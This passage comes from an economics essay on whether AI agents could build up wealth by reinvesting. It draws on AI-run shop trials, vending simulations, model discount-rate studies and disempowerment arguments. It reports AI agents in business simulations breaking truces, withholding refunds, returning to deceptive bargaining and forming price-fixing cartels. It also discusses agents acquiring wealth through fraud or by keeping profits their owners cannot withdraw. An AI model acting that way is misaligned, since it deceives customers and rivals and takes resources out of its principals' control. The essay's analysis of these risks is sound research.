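An AI agent can gain share by reinvesting only if it makes a profit, controls that profit and keeps using it in much the same way for years. Since 2025, a few agents have run small shops with real money, so there is now some evidence about each condition.

### Shops with an AI manager

Most of the trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run and watches what happens. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies put versions of the AI model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version ran the shop for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

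Newer models and better tools improved the results. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

The agent was still too generous. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds. The chief executive also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the shop got the agent to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, an AI agent can lose a fortune through its own generosity,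 even if it has no heirs to spend it.

The agent did not decide to invest its profits in either the business's new locations or its new equipment. Anthropic opened the New York and London sites because employees outside San Francisco felt left out, and Andon Labs bought the laser engraver that would make custom cubes more profitable.

Two shops that serve the general public have done much worse. Mona, an agent that manages a café in Stockholm, started in spring 2026 with 300,000 kronor (about $28,000). Less than three months later it had 18,486 kronor left, a loss of 94%, according to *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives a lower starting budget of $21,000. Some of the money went to setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish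 on the menu used.

In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs a gift shop, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. By September, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, the units of text developers use to price a model's work. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

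Cheaper AI wouldn't be enough to save the café. If each customer spends 80 kronor, ten sales bring in 800 kronor. That is less than a day's wages for one barista, and the café also has to pay for rent and ingredients.

These are weak tests of whether an AI can run a business. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, and nobody opened a matching shop with a human manager for comparison. SFist (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders didn't expect the San Francisco shop to be lucrative, but without profits, neither an AI nor a human manager has anything to reinvest.

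Failure doesn't seem to remove bad managers either. At its average rate of loss up to June, Mona's café would have run out of money in less than a week, yet it was still open in November. Its losses may have slowed, or Andon Labs may have put in more money.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations let researchers repeat the same business many times. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

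The record is about 22 times the starting money, but an agent couldn't keep multiplying its money at that rate. A vending machine holds a limited amount of stock, and once it is full, there is little left to invest in. The best plan is to reinvest at first and then let cash pile up. The scoring also counts only money held on the last day, so an agent that invested for the following year would lose points. A high score shows that an agent can trade profitably for a simulated year, but not that it would keep expanding if it could.

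In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, agents run rival vending machines. Opus 5 broke 11 truces and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so withholding refunds wasn't the best way to grow.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that did look for a new use for its money. Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor wholesale, partly for profit and partly to dictate the competitor's prices. As with AI systems that invest in restoring themselves, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is investing to get richer or to gain control.

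### Who owns the shop

Some of these agents talk, or receive instructions, as if they were owners. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the first shopkeeper's prompt, in which the agent is the owner of a vending machine and will go bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes the original idea as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input".

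These agents worked under fairly ordinary arrangements. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease for Luna's shop and gave the agent a company credit card. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained over real goods without human intervention once trading began, but the goods belonged to the employees they represented.

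All these agents are managers. If one of them had made a fortune, the company behind it could have withdrawn the money the same day. (Whether the law could let an agent own property is a separate question.)

Cryptocurrency makes it easier for software to control money, because any program that holds the key to a digital wallet can spend from it. The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that its developer, Andy Ayrey, connected to social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and fans later sent it tokens that made it a millionaire on paper. But its wealth came from gifts and speculation rather than from running a business, and Ayrey kept control of the wallet.

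A more convincing case would be an agent that earned money from customers, paid for its own computing and used the surplus to run more copies of itself, without a sponsor to cover its losses. None of the shops is close to doing this. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the total takings of the company's seven office vending machines by August 2025 at a little over $14,000, before costs. The agents could ask the company to restock the machines for a fee.

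In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform where other people can let agents with their own email, phone and banking access run a company. Andon Labs therefore has a commercial interest in making autonomous businesses seem imminent, though screens in its own shops show their losses. A clerk at Luna's shop was unimpressed, saying, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

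### How patient the models are

Researchers can measure an AI model's patience without giving it a business to run. As in experiments on people, they ask it to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. If a model is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year, its implied discount rate is ln 1.05, or about 4.9% a year.

*EconEvals* (2025) offers models a choice between $100 now and another sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It then finds the interest rate that best fits each model's answers and scores their consistency. In some versions, the prompt specifies an interest rate to use. These may be more relevant to AI-run firms, because an owner who can get an AI manager to follow a stated rate needn't care how patient it is by default. The model is also choosing for a user, so its answers may reflect its assessment of good advice.

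It isn't clear that most models have a stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of very roughly $25, $55 and $85 with various delays. Someone who discounts consistently should wait more often when the reward for waiting is bigger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, including several that reason before they answer. Some of them were small, such as Qwen3-4B, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that run shops.

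A model may also simply imitate people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13, one cent at a time. The model explained that it had no use for money and had based its answer on how impatient people usually are.

Those questions are too coarse to be useful here. Giving up one cent in 20 to avoid a three-week wait implies a discount rate of about 89% a year. People with rates of 3% and 50% would therefore answer every question the same way, even though the first might keep a fortune for centuries and the second might spend it within a few years.

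A deeper problem with all these tests is that receiving money isn't the same as consuming it. An agent that waits a year for $105 may then spend it all, while one that takes $100 now may invest it. To predict growth, researchers would have to measure how much an agent takes out of a business when it is free to choose.

They would also have to check whether the habit lasts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats stability across contexts as something to test. A change of model could also alter the habit. After Andon Labs switched Mona from Google's Gemini to GPT-5.5, the café's barista found it much more controlling, constantly asking about stock and why customers hadn't bought cinnamon buns.

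New versions from the same developer can also differ. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive bargaining tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These results suggest that a model's business habits can disappear in one version and return in the next, though these habits are not saving rates. If spending policies are equally unstable, the earlier illustration probably set their chance of surviving a yearly update too high, at 90%.

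### Bets with real money

There is less evidence on how much models bet. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest, Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while the other four had lost about 30% to 63%. Nof1 reported that under the same prompt, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's.

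One short contest can't separate skill from luck. The losses were large enough to matter in the long run, since a trader who loses 63% needs a 170% gain to recover. But to test whether a model stakes more than the Kelly rule recommends, researchers would need bets with known odds, many repetitions and several wordings of the prompt.

### Growing on other people's money

The companies that build AI models are growing much faster than the businesses the models run. They don't fit the basic calculation well either, because several of them invest more than they earn.

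Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) takes these figures from a securities filing. Even Alphabet and Meta, which are very profitable, have been spending more cash than their businesses generate, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026).

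A company that relies on its own profits can't reinvest more than all of them, so its capital can't grow faster than its rate of return. Outside money removes that limit. If a company raises new money each year equal to a fraction f of its capital, the capital grows at the rate

s × r + f.

The founders don't necessarily get richer at that rate. Suppose three companies each start with $100 million of capital, all owned by their founders. They reinvest all their profits and sell new shares for exactly what the assets behind them are worth.

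| Yearly return on capital | New money raised each year | Company's capital after five years | Founders' stake after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $249 million | $249 million |
| 0% | 50% of capital | $759 million | $100 million |
| 20% | 50% of capital | $1,420 million | $249 million |

The second company earns nothing and ends up three times as big as the first, but its founders are no richer than when they started. The third company is by far the biggest, yet its founders have done only as well as the first company's founders.

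Founders do gain if investors pay more than the assets are worth. Suppose investors value the second company at $200 million when it has only $100 million of assets, and put in $50 million. They get a fifth of the shares, and the founders keep four fifths of a company with $150 million of assets. The founders' share of the assets has risen to $120 million, although the company has made no profit. The investors have paid $50 million for $30 million of assets and will lose money unless later profits justify the price.

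Among companies, selection therefore favours the ability to attract capital as well as high returns and thrift. A persuasive forecast or a record of fast growth may help a company grow more than years of careful saving would. The optimist in the earlier case outgrew the realist in a similar way, but a company can also benefit from other people's optimism. Relying on outside capital also makes a company fragile, because if it has promised to spend many years' revenue, it needs investors and lenders to stay confident. A company that grows from its own profits can ignore a sceptical market.

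When shares are fairly priced, investors who save more still grow wealthier relative to those who save less. But the fastest-growing company may not belong to the investors who save the most, and it may not have earned the money it invests.

### Models compete for customers

When Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 as manager of the Stockholm café, the money stayed with the café. A larger balance wouldn't have kept Gemini in the job. Developers decide which models to train and keep available, and customers decide which ones to pay for. A popular model runs in more copies, but its developer gets the revenue.

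This kind of selection can favour traits that would be bad for an owner. Claude's eagerness to please cost the office shop money, but a similar eagerness may make an assistant more popular. Thrift helps a model only if its customers or developers want thrift, because the model has no wealth of its own to build up.

Ely and Szentes's self-copying machines, whose software spreads without owning anything, are therefore a better guide to the present than Ada and Ben. Those machines have a slight bias towards building more machines, and a present-day equivalent might be a model that recommends slightly more AI than a job needs. Developers could correct this in the next version if they noticed it, but they have less reason to look because they earn more when customers use more AI.

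## Estimating the human share

Today's AI models own nothing, so whatever they earn belongs to people, either directly or through companies and governments. Many forecasters expect the human share to shrink. They may mean the share of wealth, income or consumption, and these can change very differently.

### Three shares that fall while people get richer

Suppose machines do all the work, so nobody earns wages, and all capital returns 10% a year. People start with 99% of wealth and consume 5% of theirs each year. AI agents start with the other 1% and spend 1% of theirs each year on things that earn no return. Human wealth then grows by 5% a year and the agents' wealth by 9%.

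| | At the start | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consumption, compared with the start | 1 | 148 times | 22,000 times |
| Human share of wealth | 99% | 64% | 3% |
| Human share of income | 99% | 64% | 3% |
| Human share of consumption | 99.8% | 90% | 14% |

In the example, human consumption grows without limit, yet all three human shares fall towards zero. So a forecast that people will own 3% of all wealth doesn't mean they will be poor. But the whole economy would have to grow almost 700,000-fold in 200 years, and it could run out of land, energy or materials long before that.

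The shares of wealth and income match here because every owner earns the same return. They differ when people earn wages, as many people who own almost nothing do today.

People could even own nothing and still consume more every year. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on the taxes it pays. If the capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed and the state takes 4% of the capital each year, human consumption grows by about 15% a year.

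### Who owns the machines

The next table applies the same numbers to the three ownership arrangements described at the start. Where AI managers control the earnings, we assume they pay out 1% of the firms' capital each year, although the owners would like 5%.

| After 100 years | Human share of wealth | Part of all income that people consume | Human consumption, compared with the start of the first case |
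|---|---|---|---|
| People own everything | 100% | 50% | 148 times |
| AI managers retain most earnings | 100% on paper | 10% | 1,600 times |
| AI agents began with 1% | 64% | 32% | 147 times |

If people own everything, all the human shares stay at 100%, but wealth can still shift from some people to others. Suppose unusually thrifty people start with 1% of the wealth and consume only 1% of their wealth a year. After a century they own 36%, the same share as the AI agents in the last row. As long as returns don't fall, everyone else consumes the same amount whether the thrifty owner is a person or a machine.

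When AI managers retain earnings, people at first consume a fifth as much as they would like, but they catch up after about 40 years and are far ahead after a century. This depends on the managers still paying something out. If they never paid anything out, people would own everything on paper and consume nothing, as in Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines.

Selling shares would help a single owner but not people as a whole, because the buyers would also be people and the sale would not lead the firms to make more goods for them. Once investors realised that the firms would never pay shareholders anything, the shares would be worthless, no matter how many factories the firms owned.

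People might also start competing for ownership before AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over their work and expect its earnings to be divided according to how much wealth each household has when it arrives. Each household saves more to get a bigger share, but nobody gains because they all do it. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if everyone expects an equal share of AI labour. Real interest rates today are far lower than 10%, so most savers either don't expect this competition or don't think it will start soon.

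### Where AI agents could get their first stake

An agent that owns nothing can't accumulate wealth by being thrifty, because it has nothing to reinvest. Until AI agents own some capital, selection for reinvestment acts only among human owners, even if machines do all the work.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways for machines to gain resources. They could legally receive an initial endowment and then add to it faster than people do because they are more productive or more patient. They could also gain resources illegally by outwitting people or using force, and Korinek gives computer viruses as an example.

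Pay is the most obvious lawful source of money for an AI agent. Competition between copies would probably push an ordinary agent's pay down to its running costs, as with ems, but an agent with a rare skill could ask for part of the company, as human founders do. An AI manager that nobody could dismiss could also keep a firm's profits and gradually treat them as its own. Gifts like those to Truth Terminal could provide money too, if the agent itself controlled the wallet. An agent could commit fraud without anyone's permission, but the victims would try to get their money back.

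In a world with roughly $500 trillion of wealth, one lucky AI agent with $50 million would need about 400 years to own half of all wealth if its holdings grew four percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Many agents with a steady income could reach half much sooner. If they started with nothing but gained a thousandth of human wealth each year through pay, gifts and fraud, they would own half after 91 years at the growth rates above. If they gained a hundredth each year, it would take 36 years.

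*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is almost impossible to stop wealth from trickling to AI agents. To keep everything, human owners would have to charge every agent the most it could pay for the use of their capital. Feudal landlords came close to this because they knew what each farm could produce. They couldn't judge what a factory on the same land would earn, so industrialists kept much of the gain. Owners would know even less about what an AI agent could do with their capital.

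People could keep a large share of wealth without capturing all the gains, because wealth can also flow from agents to people through taxes, fees and the agents' mistakes. The post's conclusion that people would lose nearly all their share unless they captured 100% of the gains is therefore too strong. Suppose people lose 1% of their wealth to agents each year and agents lose 3% of theirs to people. If both groups' wealth otherwise grew at the same rate, people would keep three quarters of all wealth indefinitely. With the four-point growth gap, they would keep half.

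### Machines that need upkeep

Counting what people and machines own leaves out how much of the economy's output goes towards maintaining each. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both as entities that supply labour and absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. Economists usually call this use of resources consumption for people and investment for machines.

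In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α).

L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. T stands for things in fixed supply, such as land, and α is the share of income that goes to their owners. Each unit of labour needs a certain amount of output for its upkeep. Its numbers grow if it gets more than this and shrink if it gets less. The economy settles down when upkeep uses up all the output:

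s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y,

where s_h and s_m are the upkeep costs of one human and one machine.

Suppose land gets a third of income, humans and machines cost the same to maintain, and a machine does three times as much work. If we set the amount of land, human productivity and both upkeep costs to one, the model gives these results:

| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
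| Humans, before machines exist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Humans | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Humans and machines, half each | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Machines | 0 | 9 | 9 |

When humans own all the land, the economy can support twice as many people with machines as without them. People get only a third of their income from work and the rest from land. Each machine earns exactly what its upkeep costs, so it has nothing left to save. Legal freedom would make no difference, so Korinek says such machines could be "emancipated but broke".

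If the machines own all the land instead, humans can no longer earn enough from work to support themselves, and their population falls to zero while total output more than doubles. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs human customers. The case is also a good reason not to treat total output as a measure of human welfare.

Korinek then lets machines become ever more productive. The value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

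- Machines have no property rights, so people keep all the income from scarce resources.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human consumption.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide.

The model explains who can live on the income from scarce resources but not how machines would come to own those resources. Reinvestment could explain this if agents with savings bought land. The population result is only a rough guide, since people in rich countries don't have more children whenever their incomes rise. Korinek's L_h counts people's skills as well as their numbers, so a fall in L_h could also mean that people spend less on education and health.

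National accounts give a rough idea of how much humans and machines each absorb today. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides American spending in mid-2018 into human consumption (68% of GDP), investment in machines and buildings (18%), and government spending, which serves both humans and machines (17%). The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported. Korinek thinks the machine figure is much too low, because national accounts treat most of what machines use, such as electricity for a data centre, as a business cost.

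This division doesn't show whom the machines serve. A bakery's oven uses resources, but it makes bread for people. The figure would be more worrying if machines used a growing share of output for decades while human consumption did not rise.

Growth in AI output can also overstate how far resources have shifted to AI. *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that "AI GDP," adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025. Because this figure includes improvements in the models, it can rise far more than spending on AI does.

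### Tools or agents

Countries may have a strong reason to let AI systems act on their own. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares two possible economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents work alongside people or instead of them, and firms can add more agents by buying more computing power.

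Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions, such as whether one agent does the work of one person or ten. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in only about 2% of the runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

A few runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median gap was 2.6 points, and a steady gap of that size would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years.

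The comparison is designed to give an upper limit. It assumes that developers have solved how to keep AI systems safe and obedient, that agents can replace workers perfectly, and that nobody resists the change. Both worlds save the same fraction of their output, so the gap comes entirely from having more workers and researchers.

The model doesn't divide income among people either, but its equations imply that human and agent labour together always get about two thirds of output. If agents do nine times as much work as people, human wages are a tenth of that, or about 7% of output. In an economy 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, total human wages would be lower than in Tool World if agents did more than 2.6 times as much work as people. People who live on wages alone could therefore lose, though those who own shares in the agents could easily gain overall.

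### Owners who never tire of capital

Human labour could keep its value if owners want services from people. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell compared two equally rich people, one who wants a human therapist and one who is content with an AI. If both tire of machine-made goods equally quickly, they have about the same reason to save, whatever they think of human services. Someone who never tires of capital, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, has a stronger reason to save. If such people end up with most of the wealth, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

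Such owners could find a use for any amount of wealth without being greedy in the ordinary sense. Trammell mentioned people who compete for religious or political influence, and utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy beings.

Imas replied that returns would fall if most people had enough of what capital produces. Rich owners would then have less reason to invest and would consume more, which could keep people employed. This might work for a while, but it could also make the exceptional owners take over sooner. If lower returns lead ordinary owners to consume 8% of their wealth each year instead of 5%, while the exceptions still consume 1%, the growth gap widens from four percentage points to seven. The exceptions then go from 1% of wealth to half in 66 years instead of 115. Imas's reply works only if the exceptions also consume more, and he accepted that somebody who valued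 accumulation for its own sake wouldn't.

Imas has better evidence that people value human work. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by an AI. Making 500 copies instead of one sharply lowered the price of the human-made print but didn't affect the price of the AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist, which a mass-produced print didn't offer. The same preference could protect part of an ordinary job. If AI did all of a doctor's paperwork, patients might still pay for a human to explain the diagnosis.

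To explain his doubts about such services, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough yogurt, tents and transport by horse, and would spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people found new machine-made things to buy. Computing is a more mixed example. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet their share of spending has fallen. But Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 AI chip now costs more to rent than three years ago, because better models have made it more useful.

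Spending on human services can grow even as their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. Suppose the people in the opening example spend half of their consumption on services from other people. These services account for about 25% of all income at the start, 16% after one century and 0.8% after two centuries. By then, total spending on them has grown 22,000-fold, so performers and therapists could afford huge quantities of machine-made goods.

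Their customers couldn't buy 22,000 times as many performances, because the number of performers is limited. Trammell described a robot that turns into 100 robots within a year, which gives an owner who saves it a return of roughly 10,000% in robots. But if the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to that of a ballet ticket, the owner can buy no more tickets than before. People therefore compete for human services mainly with others who want them, and owners who care only about robots can become vastly richer without leaving fewer ballet tickets for everyone else.

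Imas suggested that natural selection might even strengthen the taste for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Trammell answered that birth rates might not matter much if a few owners could live forever. He seems right about ownership, since one immortal investor can hold more wealth than a billion sociable people combined. Birth rates would matter more if votes decided how the wealth was used.

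Statistics may not clearly show when a larger share starts going to machines. Patel asked how GDP would count a von Neumann probe, a machine that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself there. Trammell said labour's share, measured in the usual way, might look high even in a world full of such probes.

Suppose a machine spends $30 on electricity and $70 on parts to build a copy of itself. If a company owns the machine, the electricity is a business cost, the parts are investment and the machine's earnings count as capital income. If the law treats the machine as a person who owns itself, its earnings could count as wages and all its spending as household consumption. Labour's share of income would then rise, although no human had received anything. To measure the human share, statisticians would have to record which workers and consumers were human.

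### Does owning capital protect people?

The calculations above assume that people keep control of what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people might lose that control without any revolt by AI systems. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill these roles, institutions have less incentive to serve people. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

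Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Anyone who held back would fall behind competitors who didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, as in the opening example. In the absolute case, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because firms stop making things for customers with so little to spend. Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe by almost any standard, but people disagree more about the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues see it as an enormous loss of human potential, while *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful version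 in which people lose much of their share of wealth and influence but still live alongside AI.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that this account leaves out resistance. The account's feedback loops all make matters worse, but people have organised against new technologies, regulated them and changed how others used them. Even the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely. But people can resist most effectively while the economy still needs them, so the objection is weaker if they wait until their work has lost its value.

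The LessWrong post on capital ownership compares humans to the European aristocrats who owned most of the land and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Like the heirs to other old fortunes, they mostly missed the new businesses where growth was fastest. Even investors who own shares in such businesses usually know far less than the managers, who can often do as they like. According to the post, this problem will get much worse when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the owners.

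Some readers pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles and land, not the many who lost everything in revolutions and land reforms. Both could be true, since a family can stay comfortable for centuries while its share of national wealth shrinks to almost nothing. According to the post, most people's living standards are likely to rise.

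Another reader identified a more important weakness in the comparison. Aristocrats had to rely on industrialists and workers with interests of their own. If AI systems were completely loyal to their owners and as capable as any rival system, people who held most of the capital would also have most of the best managers. They would know about new opportunities as soon as anyone else did, and the profits would come back to them. Ownership would then protect people quite well from peaceful competition, though they would still lose share if they consumed more than other owners.

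thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on assumptions that nobody states. The assumption that courts will keep enforcing human property rights is a good example. A share certificate is a claim on other people's cooperation, much like a promise of a pension.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider whether owning capital would be safer than relying on payments from the state. They think it may be too fatalistic to expect the payments to stop, because rich countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly. That precedent is encouraging but not a close comparison, since most workers have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves. Trammell and Ho also describe a much stronger form of ownership, in which each citizen could physically shut down some of the machines. People could then go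 on strike even when nobody needed their labour, although so many off switches would create obvious dangers.

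## Asking whether rivals can copy the winning strategy

In most of the calculations so far, people lose share to AI agents because people spend more, but they could choose to spend less. Someone who wants to use wealth for art, charity or happy lives could reinvest everything now and pay for these things later, when there is far more money. If everyone who cared about the distant future did this, their fortunes would grow equally fast, and competition would favour patient investors whatever their goals.

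The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses this argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) against the fear that natural selection will leave only selfish actors. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Both need to gather resources before they can do this. The one who wants happy people would be foolish to start making people happy while the other expanded unchecked, so at first the two behave in much the same way.

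### Two patient funds and a generous one

Suppose three funds each start with $100 million and earn 10% a year. One saves for a century and then pays for medical research. Another saves for a century and then puts up statues of its founder. The third gives 4% of its wealth each year to people who are poor at the time.

| Fund | Wealth after 100 years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research later | $1.38 trillion | 49.4% |
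| Statues later | $1.38 trillion | 49.4% |
| Gifts every year | $34 billion | 1.2% |

By then the third fund has given away about $23 billion, a sixtieth of what the research fund can spend. Its policy can still be reasonable, because money that arrives in a century can't help people who are poor today.

Competition hasn't favoured research over statues, but it has worked against a goal that can't wait. Other goals fare as follows:

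| Goal | Can the spending wait? | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| As many happy lives as possible, at any date | Yes | Keeps pace |
| Keeping today's population alive and comfortable | No, but the yearly cost is roughly fixed | Falls at first, then levels off |
| Giving away 4% of wealth every year | No | Shrinks towards zero |
| Living in luxury for the next thirty years | No | Disappears with the money |

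The second row follows from the earlier result for people who spend a fixed sum. If looking after people costs 1% of an owner's starting wealth each year and capital returns 30%, the owner permanently loses only about 3% of the original stake.

A patient owner also has to decide when to start spending. If the research fund starts spending 4% a year after a century and the statue fund keeps saving, the research fund's wealth halves relative to the statue fund's about every 19 years. If growth could continue forever, the research fund would eventually lose nearly all its share no matter when it started spending. If growth ends at physical limits, the fund can wait until then and safely spend its income afterward, provided nobody can take its property.

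### What waiting costs in space

Space settlement is an extreme test of this idea, because a slower settler may get nothing. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations send out self-copying probes at the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can program its probes to expand at full speed until no new galaxies are within reach, and only then start creating happy lives.

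The probes have to carry a huge amount of data, so these instructions might add a billionth to it and slow the probes by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. These figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. A slowdown a million times larger would put the probes 10,000 light-years behind, still far less than the usual distance between large galaxies.

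Probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years, because the expansion of space carries more distant ones away. A tiny penalty may therefore not decide the race, even though it eventually would in an endless universe.

The plan relies on instructions that last for billions of years. Error-correcting codes can protect the text, but it is harder to guarantee that the probes will still interpret it the same way. The plan is also slow, and *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's experience that big, slow projects consistently lose, while fast experiments often win.

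### Why goals have mattered so far

*Why might the future be good?* offers two explanations for why evolution has produced so many creatures that put themselves first, which seems odd if selection ignores goals. The first is that animals don't plan backwards from a distant aim, so they need direct drives that lead them to survive and multiply. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that treat it as a means to something else. The second is that people can't pass on their goals reliably. Even a foundation's aims drift back towards the views of the people it can hire.

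In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) asks why patient owners don't already hold nearly everything. His main answer is that people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. Someone with 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because capital earns about 30% of output and most of the rest goes to wages. He also lists taxes and the difficulty of finding like-minded managers.

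Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove most of these obstacles. Owners could choose the goals of new machines, including the ones that manage their money. Someone with 1% of all capital would own about 1% of the machine workers, and so would collect 1% of the income from labour. Patient owners' shares would then stay roughly where they were when machines took over, so a fortune made just before that could matter for a very long time.

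His treatment of taxes is the weakest part of this argument. He suggests that machines might win political representation and so have no reason to support redistribution away from themselves, which assumes a lot about future law. He also argues that random losses wouldn't change anyone's share, because the "random people" who gained from them would be machines that capital owners owned in proportion to their wealth. That may be true of accidental losses between machines, but not of a tax or a theft that benefits humans.

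### Copying an AI system's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to competition between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that whatever such a system does to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans can do something comparable and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources they can later use for any purpose.

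The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Real competition has no comparable proof, because the players differ and the moves can do damage.

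The AI researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may not care enough about the distant future to copy a patient AI system. Christiano had described this as a one-time advantage for the AI that leaves the rest of the argument intact, but a one-time advantage can be large. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, but only one hundredth of that belongs to owners who will reinvest it fully. AI agents own the other 1% and reinvest everything. The two patient groups start with almost equal wealth, so AI agents eventually own about half of all wealth.

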